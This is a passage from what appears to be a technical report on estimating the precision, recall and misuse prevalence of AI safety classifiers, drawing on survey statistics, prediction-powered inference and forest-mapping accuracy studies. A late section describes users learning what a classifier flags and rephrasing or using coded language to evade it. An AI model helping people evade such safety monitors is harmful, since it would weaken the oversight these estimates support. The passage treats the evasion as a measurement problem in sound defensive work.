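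Experts also make mistakes. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* notes that medical studies rarely check whether a panel would reach the same diagnosis twice, although this is easy to do. A service could run this check by showing its experts some earlier conversations again, with their first decisions hidden.

The last remedy, latent class analysis, needs no expert. It treats the true label as unknown and infers each labeller's error rates from how often the labellers agree. Three labellers can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and because the frequencies of the patterns sum to one, seven of them are independent. That is exactly enough to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate. Two labellers are too few because they give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

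The basic version of latent class analysis assumes that the labellers' errors are independent. With only three labellers, fitting the model uses all seven observations, leaving none to test that assumption. If the labellers share a mistake, the model tends to count it as correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the same point about estimating language models' accuracy from their agreement. Foody recommends latent class analysis as one option and notes that some versions allow for shared errors. But the systematic review cites studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A safety team could use such a model to look for unreliable labellers, but it would still need some trusted labels to choose between the estimates.

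## Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

A language model can label far more conversations than reviewers can, but its labels are less trustworthy, and its errors bias the result. If reviewers label a small random sample of conversations that the model has also labelled, the company can use both sets of labels without that bias.

### The difference estimator

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its conversations are about programming. A language model labels a random sample of 100,000 conversations and marks 32% as being about programming. The model and human reviewers then both label another random sample of 2,000.

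| | People: programming | People: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: programming | 560 | 80 | 640 |
| Model: other | 40 | 1,320 | 1,360 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

The difference estimator takes the machine's average over the large sample and adds the average human-minus-machine gap from the small one:

estimate = average of *f* over the large sample + average of (*y* − *f*) over the small sample

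Here *f* is the model's label and *y* is the human label, each 1 for programming and 0 otherwise. The gap is (600 − 640) / 2,000, or −2 percentage points, so the estimate is 32% − 2% = 30%.

The human labels alone also give 30%, but that estimate varies more with which conversations happen to be sampled. If the small sample contained 630 programming conversations instead of 600, the human labels alone would give 31.5%. The model would label most of the extra 30 correctly and mark about 666 conversations as programming, so the gap would be −1.8 points and the combined estimate 30.2%.

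The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the model is. Let *P* be the true share and *M* the share that the model would mark if it labelled all the traffic. Over all possible samples, the first term averages *M* and the second averages *P* − *M*, so their sum averages *P*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this holds for samples of any size. A model that marked every conversation would have an average of 100% and a gap of −70 points, which again gives 30%. If the model marked each conversation at random with 50% probability, the estimate's standard error would be 1.52 points, compared with 1.02 for the human labels alone.

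The proof requires the human labels to come from a probability sample. If reviewers read only conversations that the model had marked, they would find 12.5% of them wrong and never see the ones it missed. Adding the resulting gap of −12.5 points to 32% would give 19.5%. Random selection can be hard in practice, as *Geostatistical estimation of forest biomass in interior Alaska* (2017) notes about field plots in forests. The simple average of the gaps also assumes that every conversation had the same chance of selection. AREA2's *Estimator guidance*, written for map-area software, therefore limits the difference estimator to simple random, systematic and proportionally stratified samples. If the chances are unequal, the assessor has to weight each gap by the reciprocal of the conversation's inclusion probability.

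The model must also be independent of the human labels that correct it. If engineers rewrite its instructions until it agrees with reviewers on the 2,000 conversations, the gap between its labels and theirs will be smaller there than in the rest of the traffic, so engineers should use other labels to refine the instructions. The method corrects the model only towards the reviewers' labels, so any mistakes the reviewers make remain in the estimate.

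### From forest inventories to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians call this approach model-assisted estimation. A model supplies predictions for the whole population, and a probability sample corrects them. The inference is still design-based, which means its validity rests on how the sample was drawn and doesn't require the model to be correct.

Foresters use the same approach with maps. *Improving living biomass C-stock loss estimates* (2020) describes an estimator that adds up the values of all the pixels in a map and adds a correction estimated from field plots. It expresses the benefit as a relative efficiency, where 1.5 means that an estimate from field plots alone would need 50% more plots to be as precise. The programming example has a relative efficiency of about 3.3.

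Stehman (2009), in *Model-assisted estimation as a unifying framework*, showed that two apparently different ways of estimating area from maps both belong to this family. One corrects the pixel count with an error matrix, and the other uses a regression estimator from survey sampling. The error-matrix correction for the example service can also be written as a difference estimator. The classifier's count is 20,000, and the reviewers' sample implies 5,000 false flags and 13,900 missed violations, so the estimate is 20,000 − 5,000 + 13,900 = 28,900.

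Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They state that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. Their contribution was to extend the same kind of correction to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, with confidence intervals that are valid whatever model makes the predictions.

One of their tests used 1,596 reliable labels, mostly from field visits, of whether parcels of the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015, along with a model's predictions from satellite images. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the labels and hid the rest. The model's predictions alone gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of deforested parcels. Rejecting the hypothesis of no deforestation took 21 reliable labels with the combined method and 35 without the predictions. One correctly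 labelled deforested parcel is enough to disprove that hypothesis, so the test mainly shows that the combined method gave narrower intervals than the reliable labels alone. The result describes only those 1,596 parcels, and extending it to the whole Amazon would require them to be a probability sample of the forest.

*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* has since brought the method back to mapping, but in a model-based form that treats the data as random draws from a larger hypothetical population.

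### Why rare violations gain so little

The standard error of the difference estimator is

√(Var(*f*) / *N* + Var(*y* − *f*) / *n*)

where *N* is the number of machine labels and *n* the number of human ones. With 100,000 machine labels, the first term is small. The second depends on how often people and the model disagree, because *y* − *f* is zero whenever they agree. Its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average gap. For human labels alone, the variance is *P*(1 − *P*), which for a rare violation is almost exactly its prevalence. The machine labels therefore help only if the disagreement rate is well below *P*(1 − *P*).

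In the programming example, the disagreement rate is 6% and *P*(1 − *P*) is 21%. The standard error falls from 1.02 to 0.57 percentage points. Reviewers would need about 6,600 labels to match that without the machine labels.

Now suppose that violations occur in 0.3% of conversations, and that the human and machine labels differ on only 0.3% of them all. If the model also flags 0.3% of conversations, half of its flags are wrong and it misses half of the violations. The standard error is 0.122 percentage points with the human labels alone and 0.124 with the difference estimator, so adding 100,000 machine labels does not make the estimate more precise.

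| Standard error, in percentage points | Programming (30%) | Violation (0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.02 | 0.122 |
| Difference estimator | 0.57 | 0.124 |
| Difference estimator with the best weight | 0.54 | 0.106 |
| Stratified by the machine label, Neyman allocation | 0.51 | 0.090 |

The third row uses a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ in both terms. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes its variance no greater than that of the human labels alone. For the violation, the best weight is about 0.49, but the assessor has to estimate that weight from the 2,000 conversations. Only about three of those would be violations that the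 model had caught, and one sample in 20 would contain none.

### Stratifying by the machine label

The method in the last row of the table uses the machine labels to decide which conversations people read. The model flags about 300 of the 100,000 conversations, and a simple random sample of 2,000 would include about six of the flagged ones. Neyman's formula assigns 75 of the 2,000 human labels to flagged conversations and the other 1,925 to conversations that the model passed. This lowers the standard error to 0.090 points, which would take about 3,700 human labels with simple random sampling.

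Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from violations the model missed, which are scattered among 99,700 other conversations. Stratification therefore restores only part of the gain.

Once the strata separate flagged from unflagged conversations, adding the difference estimator changes nothing. All the machine labels within a stratum are identical, so the sample can't contain too many or too few flagged conversations by chance. If reviewers labelled the two groups in proportion to their size, the standard error for the violation rate would be 0.106 points, the same as for the best weight. The two match because, as Chen and colleagues show for yes-or-no labels, the best-weighted estimator is equivalent in large samples to estimating the violation rate separately for each machine label.

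If the machine gives scores, they still vary within each stratum, and a correction can use that variation. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) combine stratification with such a correction by giving each stratum its own weight λ. They divided items into ten strata by the machine's score. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings gave an interval about as narrow as 600 would have without the machine. In simulations where the machine performed equally well in both strata, stratification did no better or worse than PPI++. The method's guarantees hold only for large samples, which is a serious limitation when reviewers find only a handful of violations.

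Most of the benefit may come from the strata rather than the correction. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the correction with and without strata on three datasets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. In the preference data, correcting an unstratified sample reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38%. After they divided the items into ten strata by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1.0% to 3.5%, and by at most 5.3% for the question-answering systems.

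They also tested a rule that uses the machine's confidence to decide where more human labels are needed. For the question-answering systems, its effect on the error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the machine's confidence in the answers in its top stratum was so high that the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) likewise found that sending people the items with low judge confidence worked about as well as choosing items uniformly at random. Its own adaptive rule saved 10.4% of the human labels. A pilot sample is therefore a safer basis for dividing the labels than a model's stated confidence.

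Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score strata and no correction, a default that suits common labels better than rare violations.

On the example service, a language model could help most in the clearly harmless stratum, where 2 sampled violations account for most of the uncertainty. Suppose the model labels a random 400,000 of the stratum's 9.8 million conversations, catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 2,000. It would flag about 360 conversations, of which 160 would be violations. Reviewers could read all 360 and a random 3,640 of the rest, keeping the number of human labels at 4,000. The standard error of the stratum's total would fall from 3,464 violations to about 1,650.

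The upper limit would improve less. Reviewers would have a 70% chance of finding no violations among the 3,640 conversations. If they found none, the stratum would have an estimated 3,920 violations of the kind the model catches, but an exact 95% interval would allow up to about 9,900 more that it misses. Adding machine labels wouldn't lower the 9,900, because that figure depends on how many conversations people have read among those the model passed.

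### Correcting language-model judges

Researchers often report the share of a model's answers that a language-model judge approves. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend correcting this share for the judge's errors and giving an interval that includes the uncertainty of the correction. They prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction to the difference estimator. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate.

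Their reason is that the human labels may come from a different population. Suppose the company in the programming example had taken its 2,000 human labels from an old test set in which half the conversations were about programming. Even if the model's two error rates were the same on that set, the average gap would be +0.5 points instead of −2. The difference estimator would then give 32.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 30%.

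That advantage disappears when reviewers label a random sample of the traffic the company wants to measure. Chen and colleagues prove that the difference estimator then has lower variance in large samples. In the programming example, the standard errors are 0.57 points for the difference estimator and 0.63 for Rogan–Gladen. For the rare violation, Rogan–Gladen has a standard error of roughly 0.22 points, nearly twice that of the human labels alone.

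Lee and colleagues also calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels used to correct it. By their formula, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both classes helps only if prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the range is about 1% to 99%, which excludes the example service's 0.29%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the stronger judges, came close, and on an easier benchmark even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks, but a judge needs an extremely low false positive rate to help when violations are rare.

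Fiedler's simulations, which showed the danger of sharing error rates between models, give another reason to collect fresh labels. In them, PPI++ intervals had close to 95% coverage even with a poor judge, because the method used human labels for each model.

### Calibrating once and extrapolating

Some teams label one dataset and then use the classifier to estimate prevalence in later ones without further human labels. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, divide this work into two phases. In the calibration phase, people label a sample of a base dataset, and the sample may include more items from some score ranges than others. The analyst estimates the share of violations at each score (the calibration curve) and applies it to the scores of the whole dataset. This method is close to the stratified estimate and relies on random sampling within each score range. In the extrapolation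 phase, the analyst has only the scores for a target dataset and must assume that some relationship between scores and true labels has stayed the same.

The choice of assumption can matter a lot. Suppose the example service's flags double to 40,000 the next week, total traffic stays at 10 million, and nobody labels anything.

| What the analyst assumes has not changed | Method | Estimated violations |
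|---|---|---|
| The share of violations among flagged and among unflagged conversations | Calibration curve | 43,900 |
| The average gap between human and machine labels | Difference estimator with last week's gap | 48,900 |
| The share of violations, and of harmless conversations, that the classifier flags | Rogan–Gladen | 67,500 |

The flag count doesn't show which row is right. Wu and Resnick suggest thinking about what causes what. If people form an intention and then write the text, more people with the same intention will produce more text of the same kind. Violations will then receive the same scores as before, which supports the last row. If the text itself determines the label, as when readers judge whether a review is helpful, a stable calibration curve is more plausible. But the curve is stable only if the mix of texts at each score also stays the same. Two kinds of conversation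 can receive the same score even though one violates the policy far more often, and the curve changes if that kind becomes more common.

Misuse could fit either description. A wave of attackers who copy an existing method fits the first. A news event that leads many people to ask about explosives might fit neither, because it could add harmless conversations of a kind the classifier often flags.

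Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier. They estimated the target's prevalence using either the old calibration curve or a mixture model. For the mixture model, they assumed that each class kept its old distribution of scores and found the prevalence that best reproduced the new scores.

| What really stayed the same | Classifier | Base prevalence | True target prevalence | Calibration curve | Mixture model |
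|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 20% | 60% | 53% | 60% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 20% | 60% | 24% | 61% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23% | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31% | 33% | 33% | 98% |

Even the weak classifier gave accurate estimates under the right assumption, but under the wrong one, its estimate barely changed when prevalence tripled in one case and was 98% instead of 33% in the other. A calibration curve understates changes in prevalence because the estimate can't leave the curve's range. If 20% of the lowest-scoring items and 60% of the highest-scoring ones are violations, every estimate will fall between 20% and 60%. The mixture model exaggerates changes because a weak classifier's scores barely differ between the classes, so a small shift in scores implies a large shift in prevalence.

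The strong classifier was off by at most about 7 points under the wrong assumption. Its advantage may not hold for rare misuse, where a classifier that is right 99.8% of the time can still miss half the violations.

Wu and Resnick also applied the framework to comments about news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Crowdworkers labelled comments from August 2021, and the researchers used scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, to extrapolate to every week of 2022. They estimated that 7.75% of comments on Reddit were toxic, 9.39% on Twitter and 12.93% on YouTube. These estimates depend on the relationship between scores and toxicity staying stable for up to 16 months after the labelling.

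Newer methods can make the same kind of assumption less visibly. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train small models called probes on a safety classifier's internal activity to predict the probability that each verdict is wrong. Averaging these probabilities estimates the error rate without new labels. But Sandoval and Topcu require the probes to be calibrated to current traffic. In Wu and Resnick's terms, this is a stable calibration curve, with the probe's output as the score. Checking it requires labels from a new random sample, which the company could also use to estimate the error rate directly.

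## Repeating the measurement as traffic and classifier change

A company that has measured its classifier once will want to do it again, to learn whether misuse is rising and whether updates help. The weekly number of flags costs nothing to collect, but it can't answer either question because it depends on three things at once:

flags = violations × recall / precision

Suppose an update raises the example classifier's recall from 52% to 70%, while precision stays at 75% and misuse stays at 28,900 violations a week. The classifier would then catch about 20,200 violations a week, and weekly flags would rise by 35%, from 20,000 to about 27,000. A 35% rise in misuse with no change to the classifier would produce the same number of flags.

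### The dispute over European logging

Forest researchers argued publicly about this problem. In *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, published in Nature in 2020, Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues reported that 26 European Union countries harvested 49% more forest area and 69% more biomass a year in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015. They counted pixels in Global Forest Change, a yearly map of tree cover loss made from Landsat satellite images, excluding losses from fires and major windstorms. Sweden and Finland accounted for over half of the increase. The paper linked the rise to growing demand for wood and warned that other sectors might have to cut their emissions further to make up for it.

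*Concerns about reported harvests in European forests* (Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues, 2021) attributed much of the jump to the map itself. One of those colleagues, Peter Potapov, helps produce the map. Its makers had improved their detection method, especially in 2015, and the map then picked up more selective logging and natural damage. Mapped losses also jumped in temperate forests in Asia and North America, while official statistics showed European timber harvests rising by only about 6%. The original study had checked for false detections but not for missed losses, and some losses missed before 2015 could have appeared on the map later, under the wrong year. A second comment, *Quantifying forest change in the European Union* (Wernick, Ciais and colleagues, 2021), objected to inferring a long-term trend from a three-year spike.

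For their *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021), Ceccherini and colleagues checked 5,337 random points in Sweden and Finland, stratified by whether the map showed a loss.

| Sweden and Finland | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped loss per year, thousand hectares | 381 | 587 | +54% |
| Loss per year estimated from the sample | 387 | 523 | +35% |
| Map's recall | 83% | 84% | |
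| Map's precision | 84% | 75% | |

The sample still showed a rise, of 35% plus or minus 16 points, but this was only about two-thirds of the mapped increase. Recall barely changed, so by the formula for flags, most of the exaggeration came from the drop in precision. The interpreters counted a pixel as harvested only if it had lost more than half its tree cover, and the newer map marked more pixels that had lost less than that. A safety classifier that began to flag more borderline material would inflate a company's misuse figures in the same way.

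In *Harvested area did not increase abruptly*, Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues argued that even 35% was far too high. They compared the map with more than 120,000 field observations from the Finnish and Swedish national forest inventories, and found that the share of harvests the map detected rose abruptly after 2015. They recalculated the mapped area as if that share had stayed the same. By their figures, the original study had overstated the increase by 188% in Finland and 851% in Sweden, which implies true increases of roughly 19% and 4%.

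The two teams still disagree about when the harvests happened. Ceccherini and colleagues identified harvests from aerial photographs and used Landsat only to find the year. Breidenbach, Ellison and colleagues later replied that cloud cover can make the Landsat composites give the wrong year, which could put a harvest in the wrong period. But the dates Breidenbach and Ellison's team used weren't independent of the map either, since they replaced the field crews' estimated year with the map's year wherever they had both. There is strong evidence that the pixel count exaggerated the rise, but much weaker evidence of how large the real rise was.

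Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini, in *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, complain that nobody had documented the 2015 change, and list four other papers that show the same jump without discussing it. The map's producers now give clearer warnings. In the usage notes for the University of Maryland's *Global Forest Change 2000–2020*, they advise against definitive area estimates from pixel counts and suggest a three-year moving average for spotting trends. A moving average smooths out noise, but it only spreads a permanent jump in sensitivity over three years. Sampling is the most robust approach because its estimates don't depend on changes in the mapping method, as Weisse and Potapov (2021) explain in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data*. They compare the map to counts of COVID-19 cases, which rose partly because testing became more available.

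### What to redo after an update

Old labels remain useful after the classifier changes. The 5,000 reviewed conversations keep the inclusion probabilities they had when the service drew them, which is how the service could estimate a recall of 65% for a new version in an earlier example. Suppose that version also flags 103 of the harmless conversations in the sample.

| Old stratum | Weight | Violations the new version flags | Harmless conversations it flags |
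|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 285 | 90 |
| Near-miss | 300 | 15 | 12 |
| Clearly harmless | 2,450 | 0 | 1 |
| Raw total | | 300 | 103 |
| Weighted total | | 18,750 | 10,550 |

The raw counts give a precision of 74%, but the correct weighted figure is 64%. Formulas that assume one stratum per class also fail here, as Tyukavina and colleagues warn, because the strata come from the old version of the classifier.

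The weighted figure also depends heavily on the one false flag from the clearly harmless stratum, without which it would be 70%. If the service still has the old week's traffic, it can run the new version on all of that traffic and label an extra random sample of the conversations that only the new version flags. Mappers similarly add sample sites where a new map shows change, then recalculate the inclusion probabilities of all the sites.

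An old sample, like a benchmark, can't provide a design-based estimate for new traffic. It also stops being a fair test once engineers have used its labels to train or tune the new version of the classifier.

| What changed | What the old sample can still do | What the service has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Test the new version on old traffic | Draw and label a sample of current traffic |
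| The scores used for sampling | Support the old estimates | Recount the strata and set new sampling rates |
| The policy | Show violations of the old policy | Relabel old conversations under the new policy before comparing periods |
| The model or people that assign reference labels | Show how the old and new labellers differ | Have the new labellers relabel a random part of it |

A change of labeller can create a false trend even if neither the traffic nor the classifier has changed. If the labellers' false positive rate rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the example service would count about 5,000 more violations a week, an apparent rise of 17%. Pinterest stores the version of the policy, instructions and model with every label, and periodically relabels old samples to keep results comparable. When it updates the scores that guide its sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by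 side. According to Dobi and colleagues, these updates have slightly changed the width of the confidence intervals but not the level of the estimates.

### Fixed, rotating and continuous samples

Mappers can keep a fixed sample of sites and revisit it for every new map. Revisiting every site each time is a lot of work, so Tyukavina and colleagues describe a routine that takes less work. An algorithm searches the satellite record for sites that have probably changed, and interpreters recheck those, along with a random subset of the others to find changes the algorithm missed. After about five years, they revisit every site.

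Rechecking last month's conversations won't show what people are doing now, so a fixed sample of conversations is useful mainly for comparing versions of a classifier. A company could follow a fixed sample of accounts, because accounts persist, but the sample would miss everyone who joined later, including banned users who came back under new names.

A rotating sample replaces some of its units each time. The Finnish and Swedish inventories measure a fifth of their clusters of plots each year, and combine permanent clusters with temporary ones. A service could likewise keep four fifths of its sampled accounts each week and replace the rest, making sure that new accounts can enter. The overlap makes change easier to measure, because an unusually bad account sampled in both weeks affects both estimates. If the errors in two weekly estimates had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the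 change would be 37% smaller than with separate samples. However, this design requires more complicated weights and repeated reading of the same people's conversations.

A continuous sample, such as Pinterest's, draws new units from each day's traffic. This is the best default for most services because every new conversation can be selected and the weights are simple.

### Late and withdrawn flags

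Some satellite systems send alerts soon after forest is cleared, so that police can catch illegal loggers at work. Tyukavina and colleagues give preliminary advice on assessing these systems, and much of it applies to safety classifiers that run continuously. They mainly recommend assessing all the alerts from a period, such as a year, because the map keeps changing and its accuracy on one day may not be typical.

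Such systems sometimes withdraw an alert when later images make it less convincing. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest considering withdrawn alerts when defining the strata, since the risk of error is probably higher among them. A safety service could do the same with flags that a second model or an appeal has reversed. Deleting these flags from the record would make precision look higher, even though the classifier had wrongly flagged some of those users. Reversing the correct flags might also have let misuse continue.

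Detection speed also matters. Suppose the example classifier catches 9,000 of its 15,000 violations within an hour and the other 6,000 in a nightly scan of accounts. Recall is 31% within an hour and 52% overall, and a company that wants to stop an attack in progress should care more about the first figure. Mappers usually report the average or median delay. A report on a safety classifier should give recall alongside the delay, because the delay covers only the violations that the classifier caught, and the median would improve if the classifier stopped catching the slowest cases.

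Delays are easier to measure in conversations than in forests. A mapper may know only that forest was cleared between two cloud-free images, and can use the midpoint as the date. A service logs the time of every message, so reviewers can mark the message where the violation began.

### How large a change a sample can detect

Two weekly estimates will differ by chance even if misuse stays the same. Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the smallest change that a comparison of two seven-day averages can reliably detect:

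smallest detectable change ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(2/7) × σ

Here σ is the standard error of one day's estimate. Averaging seven days divides the variance by 7, and subtracting one average from another doubles it. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change of that size.

The example service's weekly prevalence estimate of 0.289% has a standard error of 0.038 percentage points. If the service spreads its 5,000 labels evenly over the week, the standard error for one day is √7 times as large, or 0.102 points. The smallest detectable change is then 2.80 × 0.535 × 0.102 = 0.152 points, which is 53% of prevalence. The real figure is closer to 60%, because the standard error also grows when violations become more common. A sample large enough to estimate the level of misuse may therefore be far too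 small to detect changes in it from week to week.

Comparing four-week averages would halve the 53%. Detecting a 10% change from one week to the next would take about 140,000 labels a week. Pinterest uses a language model to label on that scale and can typically detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in three policy areas.

The smallest detectable change is a conservative threshold for an alarm. Pinterest alerts staff when a weekly shift exceeds it. If the example service set its threshold this way, at 53%, a real rise of exactly 53% would set off the alarm only about half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true rise as above it. To detect that rise 80% of the time, as the formula assumes, the service would have to investigate any shift above 37%. It could then expect two or three false alarms a year from weekly comparisons, rather than about one every four years at the 53%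 threshold.

Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because it assumes daily errors are independent. Changes in topics or the labeller's behaviour can last several days, which makes weekly averages less stable. If errors on neighbouring days had a correlation of 0.3, and those further apart had none, the smallest detectable change would be 23% larger. Pinterest therefore checks the formula against past fluctuations. In many policy areas, these fluctuations come more from labelling decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error, and extra labels don't remove them.

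Changes in recall are just as hard to detect. The example service's weekly recall estimate has a standard error of 6.9 points, so two separate weekly samples can reliably detect only a change of about 27 points and would probably miss the improvement from 52% to 70%. Running both versions of the classifier on the same sample gives a much more precise comparison, because the same few violations cause most of the uncertainty in both estimates. In the earlier example, the new version's 13-point advantage would have a standard error of about 4 points, compared with nearly 10 for separate samples.

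### When users adapt to the classifier

People who misuse an AI service can learn what its classifier flags and rephrase their requests. Suppose rephrasing moves half of the 15,000 violations the example classifier was catching into the clearly harmless stratum, while total misuse stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| Violations among flagged conversations | 15,000 | 7,500 |
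| Violations among near misses | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Violations among clearly harmless conversations | 4,900 | 12,400 |
| Total violations | 28,900 | 28,900 |
| Recall | 52% | 26% |

The number of flags falls by 38%, which a company could mistake for a decline in misuse. A new random sample would give an unbiased estimate of the total number of violations, which has not changed. With 4,000 labels in the clearly harmless stratum, reviewers would find about five violations there on average, up from two. The standard error of the estimated total would rise from about 3,800 to 5,700, because more of the violations would be in the stratum with the lowest sampling rate.

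Testing a new version on old traffic doesn't reveal this problem. The users in the old sample were responding to the old classifier, so the measured recall of 65% may not last once users learn how the new version behaves.

Adaptation also makes sampling plans outdated, so Liu suggests basing sampling weights on recent data or giving older data less influence. Outdated weights waste labels, though they don't bias the estimate. In Pinterest's simulation of an outdated risk model, the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, while the usual measure of effective sample size stayed about the same. Dobi and colleagues therefore also monitor the number of violations found.

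A minimum sampling rate in every stratum limits how imprecise the estimate can become when violations move between strata. If every conversation has a probability of at least π of entering the sample, no sampled violation can represent more than 1/π conversations. When the service selects conversations independently, the standard error of the total can't exceed √(*V*/π), where *V* is the true number of violations, no matter which strata they move to. With the example service's lowest rate of 1 in 2,450, that limit is about 8,400 violations. If the service had cut the rate in the clearly harmless stratum to a tenth of that, because reviewers had seldom found violations there, the limit would be about 26,600, nearly as large as the total.

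The minimum rate protects against violations that move to a different stratum, but not against ones that reviewers no longer recognise. If users switch to coded language that reviewers don't understand, measured misuse will fall even if actual misuse stays the same. The service should therefore update reviewers' instructions as new tactics appear, then relabel part of its earlier samples before comparing the periods.

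## Judging a published accuracy figure

Companies usually publish only one or two numbers about a safety classifier, such as a refusal rate of 0.05% or a recall of 94%. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements, so they must judge the numbers by what the company discloses about how it measured them.

### A reporting checklist

Tyukavina and colleagues provide three tables listing what a map's accuracy assessment should report about sampling, labelling and analysis. For a safety classifier, these tables reduce to eight items.

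| Item | What to report | Example service |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The unit, the period and any exclusions | All 10,000,000 conversations in one week, including blocked ones |
| Frame | What gave access to the population, and what it missed | The live stream, with a counter for each group and no gaps |
| Selection | The random method and the inclusion probabilities | Random samples at rates of 1 in 50, 1 in 300 and 1 in 2,450 |
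| Strata | How the company formed them, their sizes, and the number of labels in each | 20,000, 180,000 and 9,800,000 conversations, with 400, 600 and 4,000 labels |
| Labelling rules | The policy, the reviewers' training, whether they saw the flag, and how often they agreed | Written rules, trained reviewers who didn't see the flag, and a second review of a random subset |
| Error matrix | Estimates for the whole population, not raw counts | 15,000 correct flags, 5,000 false flags, 13,900 missed violations |
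| Intervals | A range for each measure, and the formula | Precision 71% to 79%, recall 38% to 65% |
| Deviations | Missing labels, replaced units and other departures from the plan | None |

The most useful figures a service can disclose are the size of each stratum and the number of labels and violations found in it. For the example service, that is only nine numbers, and readers could use them to recalculate precision, recall, prevalence and their intervals. They would still have to trust the labels. Tyukavina and colleagues give their top grade for label quality only if the assessors screened every label for doubt or disagreement, settled the doubtful ones by expert consensus, and used better evidence and a better procedure than those used to make the map.

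Mappers often don't meet their own standards. Morales‐Barquero and colleagues reviewed 282 mapping papers published in remote-sensing journals between 1998 and 2017. Only 32% had a reproducible accuracy assessment, meaning a probability sample, a complete error matrix and an adequate description of the reference data and sampling unit. Of all the papers, 56% included an error matrix, 14% gave a confidence interval for overall accuracy, and 11% didn't make clear how the sample was chosen. Clear guidance had existed for most of that period, so a checklist alone probably won't make AI companies report fully.

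### Prevalence on Facebook and YouTube

Meta's main measure of harmful content on Facebook is prevalence. Like Pinterest, Meta counts prevalence in views, and it estimates the figure by labelling a sample of them. The unit is easy to misread. Wei and colleagues, for example, illustrate the measure as "2 in 1000 posts" rather than views.

Prevalence describes what users saw, whatever the reason. Facebook lists four reasons: people saw the content before anyone detected it, while it was awaiting review, after a wrong decision to leave it up, or because nobody ever detected it. Prevalence therefore depends on both the speed and the recall of moderation. Suppose 1,000 violating posts would each get 100 views if left alone, and a platform catches half of them after 50 views each. Users see 75,000 violating views. If the platform starts catching the same posts after 10 views each, the total falls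 to 55,000. Prevalence drops by more than a quarter, although recall is still 50%.

YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate, the percentage of views that went to videos that break its rules. Google commissioned and paid for an outside review of the method by a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The review, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), describes a stratified sample of about 4,000 views a day. A classifier's scores define four strata, and videos without a score form a fifth. Trained reviewers label the sampled videos. YouTube adjusts the sample sizes daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. It waits 14 days after the end of a quarter to include late decisions and corrections.

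For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube reported a rate of 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points. This margin is consistent with the sampling design. Using an invented population similar to YouTube's, Barnett calculated that one day's sample would have a standard error of 0.054 points. Averaging over 91 days divides this error by √91, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.011 points.

The margin covers only sampling error. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1 harmless video in 2,000 as a violation, they would add about 0.05 percentage points to the rate, five times the published margin. Barnett thinks labelling errors are unlikely to be common, because reviewers can consult specialists and YouTube audits their decisions. But he did not evaluate the quality of the reviews or the details of the classifier, and he had no access to YouTube's data or code. His review is good evidence that the sampling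 plan is sound, but it doesn't show that YouTube followed the plan or that the 0.18% figure is correct.

Neither platform's measure gives a classifier's precision or recall. Videos that YouTube removed before anyone watched them have no views, so they are outside the population. YouTube also reported removing 9.6 million videos that quarter, but a count of videos can't be combined with a share of views to calculate recall.

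### Anthropic's refusal rate

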